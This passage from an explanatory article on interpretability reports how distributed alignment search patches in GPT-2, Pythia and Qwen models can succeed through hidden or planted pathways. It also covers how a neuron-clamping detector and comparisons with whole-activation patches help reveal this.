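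Individual results can also vary with the hardware. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 successes to 66 of 853, and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They therefore report averages over many configurations.

### What DAS does when a hidden pathway is available

DAS can converge on a hidden pathway because its loss depends only on the output. Liu and Chen measured how often this happens by training DAS on models that contained the planted pathways. The table shows the share of successful patches for which visible pathways supplied more than half of the margin.

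| Model | Gender task | Agreement task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, training mostly found the planted pathways even though each model already had a way to solve the task. On the agreement task, DAS mostly did not find the planted pathways because GPT-2's own signal was strong. Training on an unmodified model did not fully prevent the problem. When directions learned that way were applied to the modified models at various strengths, the planted pathways dominated 31 to 77 per cent of the successes on the gender task.

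A further test removed the genuine signal from the search by barring DAS from the 32 main directions of variation at the site and from the direction it had found in the unmodified model. This restricted DAS still produced the donor's answer in 8 to 26 per cent of gender cases with visible pathways, and 76 to 100 per cent of those successes were pathway-dominated. A researcher who saw only the successes might conclude that the variable also occupies a less obvious subspace.

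Liu and Chen tried to prevent this in GPT-2 by adding a penalty to the DAS loss. The penalty measures how far later MLP activations are from the space occupied by ordinary runs with the intended answer, whereas the counterfactual-latent loss compares activations at the patched site. On the gender task with visible pathways, the penalty reduced the success rate of unrestricted DAS from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The pathway-dominated share of the successes fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, so the trained direction worked mainly through the model's own computation.

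The penalty didn't fix restricted DAS. The success rate fell from 35–66 to 17–41 per cent, but the pathways still dominated at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes. The genuine signal was excluded, so the search could find little besides the pathways. Liu and Chen advise against trusting restricted searches even with the penalty, which they have tested only on GPT-2.

### Results in unmodified models

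After testing the detector on planted pathways, Liu and Chen applied it to the models without them. They flagged a successful patch if its HPC was above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical ordinary margin. They also included the indirect object task in three of the four models. They flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successes for whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches or ordinary DAS in any model and task, and none in Qwen.

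The same limit detected 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes that used visible planted pathways, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used in-range pathways. The low rates are therefore good evidence that these patches don't depend on individual neurons leaving their ordinary ranges, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unusual combinations of ordinary values.

In Pythia-6.9B, the experimenters ran restricted DAS, excluding only one main direction of variation and the direction found by ordinary DAS. The restricted search succeeded in 24 to 33 per cent of cases on average, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes exceeded the limit. This fits the argument Wu and colleagues make in their reply that a genuine signal can extend beyond a few directions, so a success outside the best-known subspace isn't necessarily an artefact.

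In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the same restriction produced 154 successes on the agreement task, and 49 of them exceeded the limit. On the gender task, 10 of 71 did. Excluding four main directions instead of one gave similar shares. All of these cases came from patching the final token at layer 20. At that site, no whole-activation or mean-difference patch exceeded the limit, and only 2 of 808 ordinary DAS successes did.

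None of the flagged Qwen cases exceeded the limit when the experimenters clamped only neurons that are almost never active, so the patches apparently pushed normally active neurons beyond their ordinary ranges. The patches also moved the site's activation 2.5 to 7 times as far from ordinary activations as whole-activation patches did. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a whole-activation patch inserts a vector that the model itself computed.

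Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because an unmodified model provides no known correct answer to check them against. Clamping is itself an intervention, and self-repair in later layers can make the measured loss larger or smaller than the true dependence. A researcher should find out which neurons left their ranges, and whether ordinary inputs can ever drive them that far, before using such a success as evidence of a mechanism.

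### Effects that work through attention

HPC clamps only MLP neurons at the final position, so it can miss a pathway that works through attention or other positions. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found signs of such pathways by comparing trained directions with whole-activation patches at the same site.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the donor's and recipient's activations, and let $w$ describe how strongly each number in the activation affects the output. To a first approximation, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. For a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching the whole activation. So one direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

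The copying network shows this cancellation exactly. It has $w = (0, 2, 1)$, and in the earlier example $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$.

| Patched direction | Change in output |
|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | +4 |
| $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | −4 |
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | +4 |
| Whole activation | +4 |

Patching along the misleading diagonal changes the output only because the patch leaves out the other diagonal, which would cancel the effect. Patching along a different direction could change the output by as much as $(\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert + w \cdot \Delta)/2$, or about 8.3. Training that always rewards a larger change would favour that direction, and the network would then output 9.3, although the donor's value is 5.

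Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same tendency in language models. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B completed film reviews with words such as "great" or "terrible". Patching one trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Inside the network, DAS with its usual loss had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at most sites, including some where the whole patch had no significant effect. The excess arose mostly through changes in later attention patterns. Most of it disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect the network itself produces.

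If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, that doesn't prove a hidden pathway is responsible, since a direction can carry the variable and also exaggerate its effect. But the larger effect isn't stronger evidence that the model uses the direction, so the comparison with the whole activation is still worth making when HPC finds no problem.

### Which claims are at risk

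No one yet knows how often trained language models contain hidden pathways of their own. Liu and Chen point out that experiments with planted pathways show only what a detector can find when a pathway exists. Their evidence comes from models of up to 7 billion parameters and a few tasks with short, fixed sentence patterns. In the two largest models, the detector covered only every second MLP layer after the patched site. They also estimated the neurons' ordinary ranges from the same kinds of prompts they patched, so a value that looks abnormal might occur on other text.

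A patch can change a model's answer through a hidden pathway, one that the model doesn't use on ordinary prompts. If a patch makes GPT-2 answer "she" only by activating a unit that is inactive on every ordinary prompt, the result isn't evidence about how GPT-2 normally chooses pronouns. It still shows that someone can control the answer by writing to the patched site.

Dormant changes matter for control. In the network with three possible answers, the patch that produces A in one context produces C in another. An engineer therefore needs to test the patch in the contexts where it will run, even if the mechanism is unimportant.
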